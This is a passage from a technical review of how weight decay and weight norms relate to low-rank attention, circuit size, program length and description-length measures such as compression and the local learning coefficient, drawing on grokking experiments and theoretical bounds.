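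Their simplest example shows how low rank arises. A two-layer linear network with weight decay of strength α learns a target matrix with squared error. Its inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and it has enough hidden units to represent every direction. The best solution reduces each singular value of the target by α, or to zero if the value is smaller than α. With α = 0.4, singular values of 1 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0. A single weight matrix would divide both by 1 + α, giving 0.71 and 0.14, so the rank would stay at two.

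To test the effect in language models, Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using AdamW. They varied the decay on the attention weights separately from the decay on the MLP weights. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95 per cent of the total. Stronger decay on the attention weights lowered this share for both products. With an MLP decay of 0.25, the models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 with an attention decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. Some pressure towards low rank therefore improved prediction slightly, but stronger pressure lost part of that gain.

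They also examined Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Its query and key weights were nearly balanced, and the two penalties were almost equal in every layer. This shows that weight decay was acting as a nuclear-norm penalty on the model's attention heads, but not how much it had reduced their rank.

The effect may be small at ordinary settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which used a more modern training set-up, the common default of 0.1 left the attention products with nearly full rank, while a decay of 1.0 cut the rank of the query-key product roughly in half. A low-rank attention head also isn't by itself evidence that weight decay compressed it, because Notsawo and colleagues found that deep linear networks could learn low-rank solutions without any explicit penalty.

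### Normalisation layers

The formulas so far depend on larger weights producing larger outputs. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a list of numbers by a measure of its size. If a normalisation layer directly follows a set of weights, multiplying all those weights by the same positive number doesn't change the function. For example, shrinking the weights (3, 4) to (0.03, 0.04) lowers their squared norm from 25 to 0.0025 without affecting the output. The representation cost of these weights is practically zero for every function, so weight decay cannot favour one function over another through their norm.

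Weight decay still affects how fast the network learns. If a weight vector is half as long, the same step turns it about twice as far. The gradient is also twice as large, because the same change in the weights is now twice as large relative to the vector's length. Each step therefore turns the vector about four times as far, so the effective learning rate is proportional to η/‖w‖². Shrinking these weights has much the same effect as increasing the learning rate.

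Under plain gradient descent, the norm settles at a level that we can calculate. Changing only the length of w has no effect on the loss, so the gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηα‖w‖². When the two are equal,

η‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2ηα)

The left side is the angle through which the weights turn at each step. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.0005, it is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling α doubles this angle but doesn't favor a smaller or simpler circuit. The calculation assumes that the learning rate and the typical size of the gradient change slowly.

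In most transformers, this applies to only some of the weights. A common design normalises the residual stream each time a layer reads from it, so multiplying all the weights that write to the stream by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Shrinking the output of just one circuit, however, reduces its share of the stream. The size of weights that read from the normalised stream, such as W_Q, also still affects the function. If the model normalises its queries and keys too, the scale of W_Q no longer matters and the nuclear-norm result doesn't apply.

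The change matters for Varma and colleagues' explanation, which works only if larger logits require larger weights throughout a circuit. If the network normalises the stream just before computing the logits, their overall size depends only on the final matrix and any trainable multipliers (*gains*) in the normalisation layer. The norm of the earlier weights is then a poor measure of how efficiently a circuit produces its logits.

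### The optimiser

The optimiser also affects what weight decay rewards. Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with large and small gradients take steps of similar length. *Coupled* weight decay adds αw to the gradient before this division, while *decoupled* weight decay, used in AdamW, subtracts ηαw directly from the weight.

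Under coupled decay with α = 0.001, two weights of size 0.1 both have a decay term of 0.0001. If the first weight has a gradient of 0.01 and the second has a gradient of 0.00001, decay is 1 per cent as large as the gradient for the first and ten times as large for the second. Adam adds each weight's gradient and decay term, then scales both sums to about the same step size, so the second weight shrinks almost as fast as the learning rate allows. Coupled decay therefore shrinks weights with small gradients far more than the formula α·½‖θ‖² suggests.

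When a weight's gradient keeps the same sign under AdamW, each Adam step moves the weight by about η. Decay shrinks it by ηα|w| per step, so it stops growing when |w| = 1/α. This suggests that AdamW limits the largest weight instead of the sum of squares. However, Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW comes to rest at the same points as training with an L2 penalty of a different strength.

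A short calculation reconciles the two. Let ḡ be the average gradient of a weight and s the typical size of its random variation between batches. Adam's average step is roughly η·ḡ/√(ḡ² + s²), so the weight comes to rest when

|ḡ| / √(ḡ² + s²) = α|w|

If the noise is much larger than the average gradient, this becomes |ḡ| = αs|w|, which is the condition for an L2 penalty of strength αs. If there is almost no noise, the left side is 1 and the weight settles at a magnitude of 1/α. With α = 0.1, that limit is 10, whereas the weights in a layer with a thousand inputs typically start at a few hundredths. Even for a weight of 1, the L2 condition is off by half a per cent. So for weights of ordinary size, AdamW's penalty is close to a sum of squares in which weights with noisier gradients count for more.

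Muon, a newer optimiser, changes the update for a whole weight matrix so that all its singular values are about 1. Each step can then increase the matrix's largest singular value (its *spectral norm*) by at most about η. With decoupled decay, the spectral norm cannot settle above 1/α. In the earlier example with the unknown entry x, the tightest spectral-norm limit that still allows the matrix to fit the data gives x = −2 and two equal singular values of 2.24. An L2 penalty on a two-layer linear network instead gives x = 0.5 and a matrix of rank one. A limit on the largest entry doesn't distinguish between the three options, because the largest entry is 2 in all of them. Limits like these affect the solution only if the weights grow large enough to reach them, and training may end long before then.

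### The same algorithm in circuits of different sizes

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details of training affect the size of a circuit. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units on addition modulo 31, holding out 40 per cent of the pairs for testing. The standard version used Adam with coupled decay.

The researchers define a neuron's *credit* as the gradient of its incoming weights. Their main intervention rescales these gradients in the first hidden layer so that every neuron's has the same length, while keeping their directions. To measure the size of the resulting circuit, they take the norm a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculate the *participation ratio*:

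(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n)² / (n·(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_n²))

The ratio is 1 if all n neurons have equal outgoing norms and 1/n if only one has any outgoing weight. For two neurons with norms of 3 and 1, it is 16/20 = 0.8.

Averaged over five seeds, equalising credit raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.99, equivalent to going from 154 to 254 equally used neurons. To find out why, Sager and colleagues rescaled the credit and the weight decay of each neuron separately.

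| What they rescaled for each neuron | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.606 | 84 | 99.5% |
| Credit | 0.993 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Weight decay | 0.993 | 0 | 97.9% |
| Both, by the same factor | 0.574 | 92 | 99.6% |

Changing only the decay had the same effect as changing only the credit, and changing both by the same factor had almost no effect, so the result depended on the ratio of credit to decay. A neuron with little credit relative to its decay shrinks until it contributes almost nothing, as in the example of two weights under coupled decay.

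The large and small circuits used the same algorithm, the sum of cosines known from earlier grokking experiments. When Sager and colleagues fitted this formula to each network's logits on the training pairs, the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair, in both versions of the network. It explained only 57 per cent of the variation in the standard networks' logits and 42 per cent in the equalised networks', but the rest showed little sign of a second algorithm shared across seeds.

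Outgoing norms overstate how evenly the neurons contribute. Equalising credit raised the ratio from 0.34 to 0.81 when Sager and colleagues weighted each outgoing norm by the neuron's average activation, and from 0.42 to 0.80 when they measured how much removing each neuron changed the correct logit. Contributions became more even on every measure, but the 99 per cent figure applies only to the outgoing weights.

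The parameter norm hardly changed, from 26.1 in the standard networks to 26.7 in the equalised ones. The average gap between the right logit and the largest wrong one was also similar, at 5.0 and 5.2 respectively. The two kinds of network were therefore about equally efficient by norm per logit, the measure Varma and colleagues used, although one kind used far more neurons than the other.

The small circuits formed during the delay before generalisation. The participation ratio was at least 0.997 when the networks first fitted the training data, and had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95 per cent. After a network had grokked, switching it to equalised credit raised the ratio above 0.95 within 300 epochs. The generalising solution was therefore possible without the smaller circuit.

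Normalisation doesn't remove this effect if each neuron has a trainable gain that is subject to weight decay. In networks with such gains, the ratio was only 0.37, and rescaling the decay on each neuron's gain and outgoing weights raised it to nearly 1. The type of decay mattered even more. With AdamW and no decay on normalisation parameters, the standard ratio was already 0.91, and equalising credit raised it only to 0.96. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Adam with coupled decay left 24 per cent of the MLP units nearly unused, compared with 0.9 per cent for AdamW. The difference between 60 and 99 per cent therefore applies mainly to coupled decay, and probably doesn't carry over to the many language models trained with AdamW.

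The nearly unused neurons helped the networks learn a related task. When Sager and colleagues retrained the networks on subtraction, those with concentrated circuits needed about 640 epochs and those with distributed circuits needed about 1,540. When the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons before retraining, the concentrated networks needed about 1,200 epochs. The distributed circuits, however, were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

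Pruning doesn't give a fixed size for the algorithm either. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the researchers removed neurons one at a time while test accuracy stayed above 95 per cent. This left 33 to 98 neurons in the standard networks, 138 to 229 in those with equalised credit and 14 to 22 in those with decayed gains. We therefore can't infer the size of a network's circuit from the fact that it uses the cosine algorithm, or from the size of the circuit in another network trained on the same task.

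## Does a small weight norm guarantee a small circuit or a short program?

Sager and colleagues' modular-addition networks had almost the same norm, although some spread the computation over far more neurons than others. The norm therefore doesn't determine a circuit's size, but it can limit how large the circuit is. For certain kinds of network, researchers have proved that a small enough norm forces the network to compute something simple, meaning something with a short logical formula, a small circuit or a short program, depending on the architecture and which norm is small.

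### Formulas in a two-layer network

The easiest case is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on functions that take a string of bits and return one bit. The bias of each ReLU unit is fixed at 1 minus the number of its weights that equal 1. A unit with weight 1 on bit a and −1 on bit b then computes relu(a − b), which for bits is the same as "a and not b". The output is 1 if any unit is active, so the network computes an OR of ANDs.

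Logicians call a formula of this shape a *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) and each bit or negated bit in it a *literal*. Each literal corresponds to one nonzero first-layer weight, whose square is 1. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), concludes that for functions of any size, the smallest squared norm of the first layer exactly equals the number of literals in the function's shortest DNF formula. The network may also flip its final answer, so the formula can instead describe the inputs that give 0.

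The shortest formula for the parity of k bits has k·2^(k−1) literals. Every AND has to mention all k bits, because flipping an unmentioned bit would change the parity without affecting the AND. For 16 bits, that makes 524,288 literals, and the network with the smallest norm has exactly the same units as the lookup table. Of the four parity circuits, the lookup table had by far the largest norm, but the other three don't fit this architecture. Count and fold needs output weights of both signs, and the tree and the chain need more layers. Minimizing the norm therefore finds the smallest circuit only among those the architecture allows.

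Gradient descent doesn't work directly on weights with three possible values, so Mingard used a random search that was less likely to accept changes that raised the loss or the norm. In one example, the network had to compute the parity of four of seven bits. Without a penalty on the norm, the search found a simple but not minimal network with 89 per cent test accuracy. With a small penalty, it found the shortest formula, which has eight ANDs, and reached 100 per cent.

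The penalty stopped helping when the parity involved five or more bits. For the parity of all seven bits, test accuracy got worse as the number of training examples grew. This is probably because changing one bit of a string always reverses its parity, whereas a short formula tends to give similar strings the same answer. Factors other than the norm also influenced the search. When Mingard sampled random weights for networks with four inputs, functions with short formulas generally came up more often, but parity functions came up less often than other functions with formulas of the same length.

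### Circuits in a residual network

Jacot studies networks with a residual stream, many layers and real-valued weights. The central idea is that if no weight matters much, most of them can go. To measure how much a weight θ_i matters, we multiply its size by the typical change in the output f for each unit of change in the weight. Adding up these scores gives

R_lin(θ) = sum over i of |θ_i| · ‖∂f/∂θ_i‖

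Now suppose we prune the network at random. We multiply each weight by P_i/λ_i, where P_i is a random whole number with average λ_i, drawn from a Poisson distribution. If λ_i is small, P_i is usually 0 and the weight disappears. In the rare cases where it survives, it becomes much larger, so its average value doesn't change. Writing a_i for the score of weight i, we get approximately

expected squared error ≈ sum of a_i²/λ_i

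expected number of remaining weights ≤ sum of λ_i

The best choice makes λ_i proportional to a_i. Reaching an error of ε then takes at most about R_lin²/ε² weights, however many the network had originally.

Suppose a network averages a million inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. Each weight is 0.000001, so R_lin is 1. About 100 randomly chosen connections are enough to approximate the average with an error of 0.1. Similarly, a poll of 100 people is about equally accurate whether the population is a million or a billion.

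This calculation ignores how errors in different weights combine. For the rigorous proof, Jacot uses a stricter measure, R(θ), which also accounts for the largest value of each activation and how much later layers can amplify an error. If R is small, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can reproduce the network to within ε using about R²/ε² gates, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The number of gates needed to compute a real-valued function depends on the accuracy required. Suppose it grows as ε^(−γ), where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ. The poll has γ = 2, the usual rate for random sampling, or Monte Carlo. Jacot calls the range γ > 2 "harder than Monte Carlo" and proves that if many functions in this range each have circuits of this size, their average does too, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the number of functions.

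A direct circuit for the average of a million functions would contain a circuit for each one. The proof instead uses a sample of the functions, with rough circuits for many of them and precise circuits for only a few to correct the result. When γ is above 2, the few precise circuits contain most of the gates, so sampling adds only a constant factor. When γ is below 2, sampling alone would take about 1/ε² circuits, which is more than the number of gates needed for a single function.

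Averaging matters for training because a gradual change from one simple function to another passes through mixtures of the two. If the mixtures are also simple, a penalty on complexity need not prevent the change. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, so halving the error would take roughly 260,000 times as many gates. The estimate is rough because it applies a formula for squared error to a published trend in prediction loss.

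The main theorem is a *sandwich bound*, which limits the network measure from both sides by circuit size. To turn a circuit into a network, Jacot replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign, each of which takes a few ReLU units. If circuits with about ε^(−ω) gates can approximate the function, the resulting network has an R of about ε^(1−ω). Pruning the network to turn it back into a circuit gives about

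R²/ε² = ε^(2−2ω)/ε² = ε^(−2ω)

gates, which is the square of the original number. With ε = 0.1 and ω = 3, a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes a network with an R of about 100, and the network may turn back into a circuit of a million gates. Minimising R therefore guarantees a circuit no larger than roughly the square of the smallest one.

The true gap may often be narrower. For a function built from a series of smooth steps, each with ten inputs and two derivatives, the guaranteed number of gates grows as ε^(−6.5). The best possible rate is ε^(−5), and squaring that would give ε^(−10). Jacot suspects the full gap arises only when the best circuit has highly irregular intermediate results.

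A function can also require a large R without needing a large circuit. A few gates can test whether a number is greater than ½, but the answer jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a network with a small R cannot change its output so abruptly. The theorem therefore requires the function to have some smoothness as well as a small circuit.

### Why R is not the norm that weight decay penalises

Weight decay does not necessarily find small circuits as measured by R and R_lin. These are weighted L1 measures, in which each weight counts according to its effect on the output, whereas weight decay penalises the unweighted sum of squares, or something close to it under AdamW. The two can differ greatly. If a circuit multiplies its input by twenty weights in sequence, each equal to 2, its squared norm is only 80. For an input of 1, its R_lin is about 21 million, because the other nineteen weights amplify any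 change in one weight.

The measures also differ on mixtures. Splitting a deep path into equal parallel paths raises its minimum squared norm, as we saw earlier, but leaves R_lin unchanged. This is one reason Jacot doesn't use the L2 norm, which in deep fully connected networks mainly limits a form of rank and penalises averages. The sandwich bound therefore doesn't show that ordinary weight decay minimises circuit size, even approximately.

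### Programs in a looped transformer

The norm that weight decay penalizes appears in a theorem about looped networks. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly. Its context gains one blank position after every step, so its memory can grow without limit. Special neurons determine when it outputs a symbol and when it stops. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and lies between −M and M.

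Let ‖θ‖_p^p be the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, so that p = 2 gives the squared L2 norm. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K, the theorem is

min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K / log₂K

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The formula holds for any p ≥ 1. The proof has two parts, one that turns a network into a program and one that turns a program into a network.

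A network with N nonzero weights can be turned into a program of about N·log₂N bits, plus smaller terms. For 1,000 weights, that is roughly 10,000 bits. The program consists of a fixed simulator for looped transformers and a list of the nonzero weights. Deleting every unit that has no nonzero incoming weights leaves matrices with at most about N rows and columns, so recording the column of each weight takes about log₂N bits. The rows and values add only a constant number of bits per weight when the weights have the minimum size δ. Since K is the length of the shortest program, N cannot be much smaller than K/log₂K.

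**From a program to weights.** The positions of the nonzero weights can store information even if those weights are all equal. There are enough ways to place 100 identical weights in a 100 × 100 matrix to store about 803 bits, or 8 bits per weight. Musat stores the program this way, in a larger matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ.

To read the entry in row i and column j, the network selects column j, adds δ to row i, subtracts δ from every row and applies a ReLU. Since each entry is either 0 or δ, row i keeps its entry and every other row becomes 0. Two counters step through the matrix until the network has copied the whole program into its context. The network then runs the program by simulating a universal computer, which takes a fixed number of weights regardless of the program's length. In a large matrix, the counters and the reading mechanism need far fewer weights than the stored program,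 so the total is about K/log₂K weights of size δ.

The two sides match closely only for very long programs. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000, but the matrix dimensions in the proof give about 375,000 nonzero weights. Those dimensions don't work for programs of 65,536 bits or fewer. They are convenient for the proof and not tuned for short programs, so a better construction could narrow the gap. However, the theorem gives no precise prediction at these sizes. The paper is a preprint, and Musat used AI tools to help construct the proofs.

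### The smallest nonzero weight

The first half of the proof depends on a simple fact about δ. Every nonzero weight w has an absolute value of at least δ, so |w|^p/δ^p is at least 1. Adding this up over all the weights gives

N ≤ ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p

If every nonzero weight has magnitude at least δ = 0.1, a network with a squared norm of 100 can have at most 10,000 nonzero weights. A small norm therefore means that the network has few nonzero weights and can be described by a short program.

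The argument fails without a minimum weight size, because any number of weights can together have a given norm if they are small enough. Even one real weight between 0 and 1 can store a program of any length in its binary digits, although its square is less than 1.

Computers do store weights with limited precision, which is part of Musat's reason for assuming a fixed δ. But a common 16-bit format can represent numbers as small as 0.00000006. If δ is that small, a squared norm of 100 allows about 28 quadrillion nonzero weights, far more than any existing network has. The bound is much more useful when the weights are coarse. For example, if every weight is −1, 0 or 1, as in the two-layer networks, the squared norm equals the number of nonzero weights.

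Jacot's result does not require weights to have a minimum size because it allows an error of ε in the output. Many tiny weights can have a large combined effect, but a random sample of them, scaled up, can replace them within that error.

### What loops change

In a network without loops, each step of a computation needs its own weights, so a suitable norm can limit the size of the circuit, including its repeated parts. In a looped network, repeating a step adds no weights, so the minimum norm depends on the length of the program but not on its running time.

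For example, a program that factors a large number by trying every possible divisor is only a few lines long, but it could run for longer than the age of the universe. A looped transformer could store this program with a small weight norm. A network without loops would need separate parts for all the divisions, unless it used a faster method. If the faster method takes more code, the looped network with the smallest norm will use the slow one. Limiting the number of loops during training would rule out the slow method if it couldn't finish within that limit.

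An ordinary language model has no loop within a forward pass, so circuit size is the closer comparison. But when it writes a long answer, it applies the same weights again for each new token, reading the tokens it has already written. Musat expects the theorem to extend to most looped networks that can run any program, and suggests changing the construction for models that turn their internal state into a token after each step.

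A looser result covers networks that use floating-point numbers, the usual format for storing weights on computers. *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* relates the size of such networks, when they can run for unlimited time, to the size of equivalent sets of logical rules. Each size is at most a polynomial function of the other, so one could still be the square or cube of the other. The result does not involve the weight norm.

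| | Mingard | Jacot | Musat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two layers, first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1 | residual, without loops, real weights | looped transformer, weights in multiples of δ |
| Quantity minimised | squared norm of the first layer | L1 measure weighted by effect on the output | sum of absolute weights to the power p |
| What it tracks | literals in the shortest DNF formula | gates in an approximating circuit | length of the shortest program, divided by its logarithm |
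| Accuracy | exact | up to a square, constants and logarithmic factors | ratio approaches 1 for very long programs |

### Can training reach the minimum?

Part of each result applies to any network of the right kind, even if its norm isn't minimal. The weights of a looped transformer always give a program, and those of a residual network always give a prunable circuit. If a looped network has twice the minimum squared norm, its program is at most about twice as long as the shortest one, provided the program is long enough for the theorem to be accurate. If a residual network has twice the minimum R, the pruning bound allows four times as many gates. Reducing the norm is therefore useful even if training doesn't reach the minimum.

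None of the three results shows how close training comes to the smallest norm, and there is good reason to expect it to fall short on some tasks. No algorithm can always find the looped transformer with the smallest norm, because that norm would give a close estimate of K for long programs, and no algorithm can compute such estimates in general. Finding the shortest DNF formula is possible but NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

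The strength of weight decay matters too. Musat proves that minimising the loss plus the norm penalty compresses the data almost as well as possible, but only if the penalty's strength suits the task. With the loss measured in bits, each weight of size δ should add about log₂C to the total, where C is the total number of bits needed to encode the best program and the remaining errors. Researchers don't know C in advance, but a rough guess may be enough, because the penalty per weight is about 20 bits when C is a million and only about 30 when C is a billion.

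It is also unclear whether random weights are likely to produce functions with a small minimum norm. Musat considers ever larger looped transformers whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Almost none of these networks have a small norm if the expected number of nonzero weights keeps growing, and almost none ever produce any output if that number stays finite. But a network with a large norm can still compute a simple function, and Musat leaves open whether random weights favour short programs in the first case.

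Jacot is more hopeful about training because it might learn a large circuit in pieces. If the best circuit is a sum of smaller ones, the search time could grow exponentially with the size of the largest piece rather than the whole circuit. Early results suggest that training pauses at a series of plateaus and learns roughly one new piece each time it leaves a plateau. Jacot has not yet proved this, and a proof would have to show that gradient descent gets past every plateau.

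## How is the description length of a trained network measured?

Musat's theorem connects the norm of a looped transformer to its description length only because every weight is a multiple of a fixed δ. Ordinary training doesn't restrict weights this way, so measuring description length requires first deciding how precisely to state each weight. A weight needs fewer bits if it can change slightly without harming the network's answers.

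### Two-part codes and precision

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs and have agreed on a network architecture, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender can transmit the weights of a trained network, followed by a correction for each of its errors. This message is a *two-part code*:

description length = bits for the model + bits for its errors

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and correct its errors. Storing the answers in a table doesn't reduce this total. Each answer to a sum modulo 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so 2,554 answers take about 17,400 bits. A network that stores them one by one has no errors to correct, but its weights hold the same 17,400 bits. A network that computes the sums by a rule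 may need far fewer.

The number of bits needed for one weight depends on its range and on how much error is acceptable. Suppose the sender and receiver both know that a weight lies between −1 and 1. Ten values (−0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9) are enough to state it with an error of at most 0.1, and choosing one of them takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An error of at most 0.001 requires 1,000 values, or about 10 bits. Halving the acceptable error adds one bit, as does doubling the range.

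Extra precision in a weight is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on errors than it adds to the description of the weight. Increasing the precision from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 6.6 bits. If the coarser weight adds 0.01 bits of error per training example, it adds 1 bit for 100 examples and 100 bits for 10,000. The extra precision is therefore worthwhile for the larger dataset but not the smaller one.

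Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied two-part codes to neural networks and showed that weight decay is a crude version of one. Suppose the sender and receiver expect the weights to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and round them to steps of width t. A weight w then takes about

log₂(2.5σ/t) + 0.72·(w/σ)² bits

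If σ and t are the same for every weight, the first term is constant and only the sum of squares varies. Hinton and van Camp call this fixed precision "a terrible waste of bits". With σ = 1, a weight of 3 that can be off by 0.1 takes 10.1 bits, and a weight of 0 that can be off by only 0.001 takes 10.3. Weight decay penalises only the first, and heavily, even though the two take almost the same number of bits.

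Their alternative adds random noise to each weight and lets training adjust the amount. The sender picks a precise value at random from the noisy range and transmits it in full. Once the receiver has reconstructed the correct outputs, they can repeat the training, recover the range and work out which random bits the sender used to pick the value. The message has delivered those random bits as well, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from its length. For σ = 1 and a weight that averages 0, the net length is 9.2 bits with noise of 0.001, 2.6 bits with noise of 0.1 and 0 bits with noise of 1. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this subtraction to work by Wallace in 1990.

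### Compressing networks as they grok

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used lossy compression to track description length during grokking. They reject parameter count as a measure of complexity because it stays constant while a network goes from guessing to answering correctly. They also reject the norm, and in a summary of the paper they compare a network whose weights are all 10 with one whose weights are all 1. The first has ten times the norm of the second, but a single repeated number describes either network.

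This example is a good argument against the raw norm but a weaker one against the measure Varma and colleagues used, because they compared norms at equal logits. A more general argument is that a weight holds log₂(range/precision) bits, and weight decay limits only the range. A network can still store information in the fine detail of small weights.

Compressing the file of weights doesn't work either, because the weights contain noise from their random starting values and from the randomness of training, and noise can't be compressed. When DeMoss and colleagues ran the compression program bzip2 on the raw weights, the compressed size hardly changed during training. They therefore looked for a rougher copy of the network whose loss on the training data differed from the original's by at most ε.

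Their procedure has three steps:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a lower-rank approximation if this takes fewer numbers. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, for example, while an approximation of rank 20 takes about 12,800 numbers.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a step size Δ.
3. Compress the result with bzip2.

An automatic search tries different ranks and values of Δ and keeps the smallest file that stays within ε. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression.

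DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In the networks that grokked, complexity rose as they memorised the training data and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation memorised the data, kept their high complexity and never generalised. The compressed file describes the whole network, so it includes both the memorising and the generalising circuits while they coexist. The fall in complexity is therefore consistent with the memorising circuit fading after the generalising one has formed.

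The main results use a generous tolerance, ε = 1. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, a rise of 1 means the typical probability of the right answer drops from nearly 1 to 0.37. Over 2,554 training sums, this allows about 3,700 bits of extra loss in total. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances, so it doesn't depend on this choice.

However, low complexity did not give a mathematical guarantee of generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues put their compressed sizes into a known formula that gives an upper limit on test error based on training error and description length. None of the compressed sizes was small enough for the limit to be useful. They attribute this to using large networks on a small dataset.

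### The local learning coefficient

Rounding weights to a grid treats each weight separately, but changes to different weights can cancel out, as when a ReLU unit is rescaled. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, considers all nearby settings of the weights together. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) use it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* to define a measure of complexity for a particular trained network.

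Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around the trained weights in which the loss is at most ε above its value there. As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

λ is the *local learning coefficient*, c is a constant, and m is a whole number whose effect is smaller. A network with a small λ has many nearby weight settings that work almost as well, so specifying one of them takes fewer bits. The table shows three possible loss functions for a network with two weights, each measured from its trained value.

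| Rise in loss | λ | Effective parameters (2λ) | Shrinkage of the volume when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 2 | 100 times |
| w₁² | ½ | 1 | 10 times |
| w₁⁴ | ¼ | ½ | 3.2 times |

In the first row, the low-loss region is a disc with radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1. In the second, w₂ has no effect, so only the region's width shrinks, in proportion to √ε. In the third, the loss is so flat near the trained value that w₁ counts as half a parameter. For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss in d dimensions, 2λ equals d, but in most neural networks 2λ is less than d.

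The count of effective parameters can differ from the number of weights in use. Suppose the loss rises by (w₁w₂)², so it increases only when both weights are wrong. Both weights matter, but λ is still ½, the same as for a single weight. A network with a backup mechanism can therefore take more weights to write down without having a larger λ.

Unlike the norm, the coefficient doesn't change under smooth, reversible changes in how we write down the weights, including the rescaling of ReLU units. *The Local Learning Coefficient* argues that this property is desirable because two models that are essentially the same should have the same complexity.

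Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient λ to two-part codes. With n training examples, the data can't support distinctions finer than about 1/n, so the model only needs to be specified to that tolerance. They prove that a suitable two-part code is then about λ log n longer than a code built from the true source of the data, assuming independent examples and a network that can match the source exactly. For a million examples, the excess is about 10,000 bits for a regular model with 1,000 parameters, or about 1,000 bits if only 100 of those parameters are effective.

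Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, calculated λ for networks with one layer of K units that square their inputs, trained on addition modulo p. Each unit has 3p weights, one of which is redundant because of rescaling, so a typical solution has

λ = K·(3p − 1)/2

With p = 113 and K = 100, the formula gives 16,900. If a solution uses only 20 distinct units, it gives 3,380, under some further conditions. On this account, grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. Bayesian learning with enough data favours the lower λ when both solutions fit equally well. The theory doesn't predict when gradient descent will move from one to the other, and Cullen and colleagues studied the timing only by measuring λ during training.

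### How researchers estimate the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. The usual method starts from the trained weights w\* and lets them wander at random, with a preference for settings that have a low loss or lie close to w\*. It samples weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²)

where L is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the sampling avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it keeps w near w\*. The estimate is

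λ ≈ nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*)

If we ignore the pull towards w\*, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds exactly ½ to this estimate. A direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. These values match the table.

The pull reduces how much each direction adds to the estimate. If the loss rises by hw²/2 along a direction, that direction adds ½·nβh/(nβh + γ) instead of ½. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so a direction with h = 1,000 adds 0.495, one with h = 10 adds 0.25, and one with h = 0.1 adds 0.005. Even with perfect sampling, the estimate therefore mostly counts directions in which the loss rises steeply enough.

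Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on these settings and may be systematically wrong. The theoretically recommended value, β = 1/log n, made sampling unstable on their models. At nβ = 30, an average rise in loss of 1 gives an estimate of 30 even for a network with billions of weights. The estimates are therefore better suited to comparing networks than to counting their effective parameters.

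### Does the coefficient predict compressibility?

As a check, Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with how well the weights tolerate rounding. An informal version of their argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. If ε = 0.01, a regular model with λ/d = ½ needs about 3.3 bits per weight, and a model with λ/d = 0.1 needs about 0.7.

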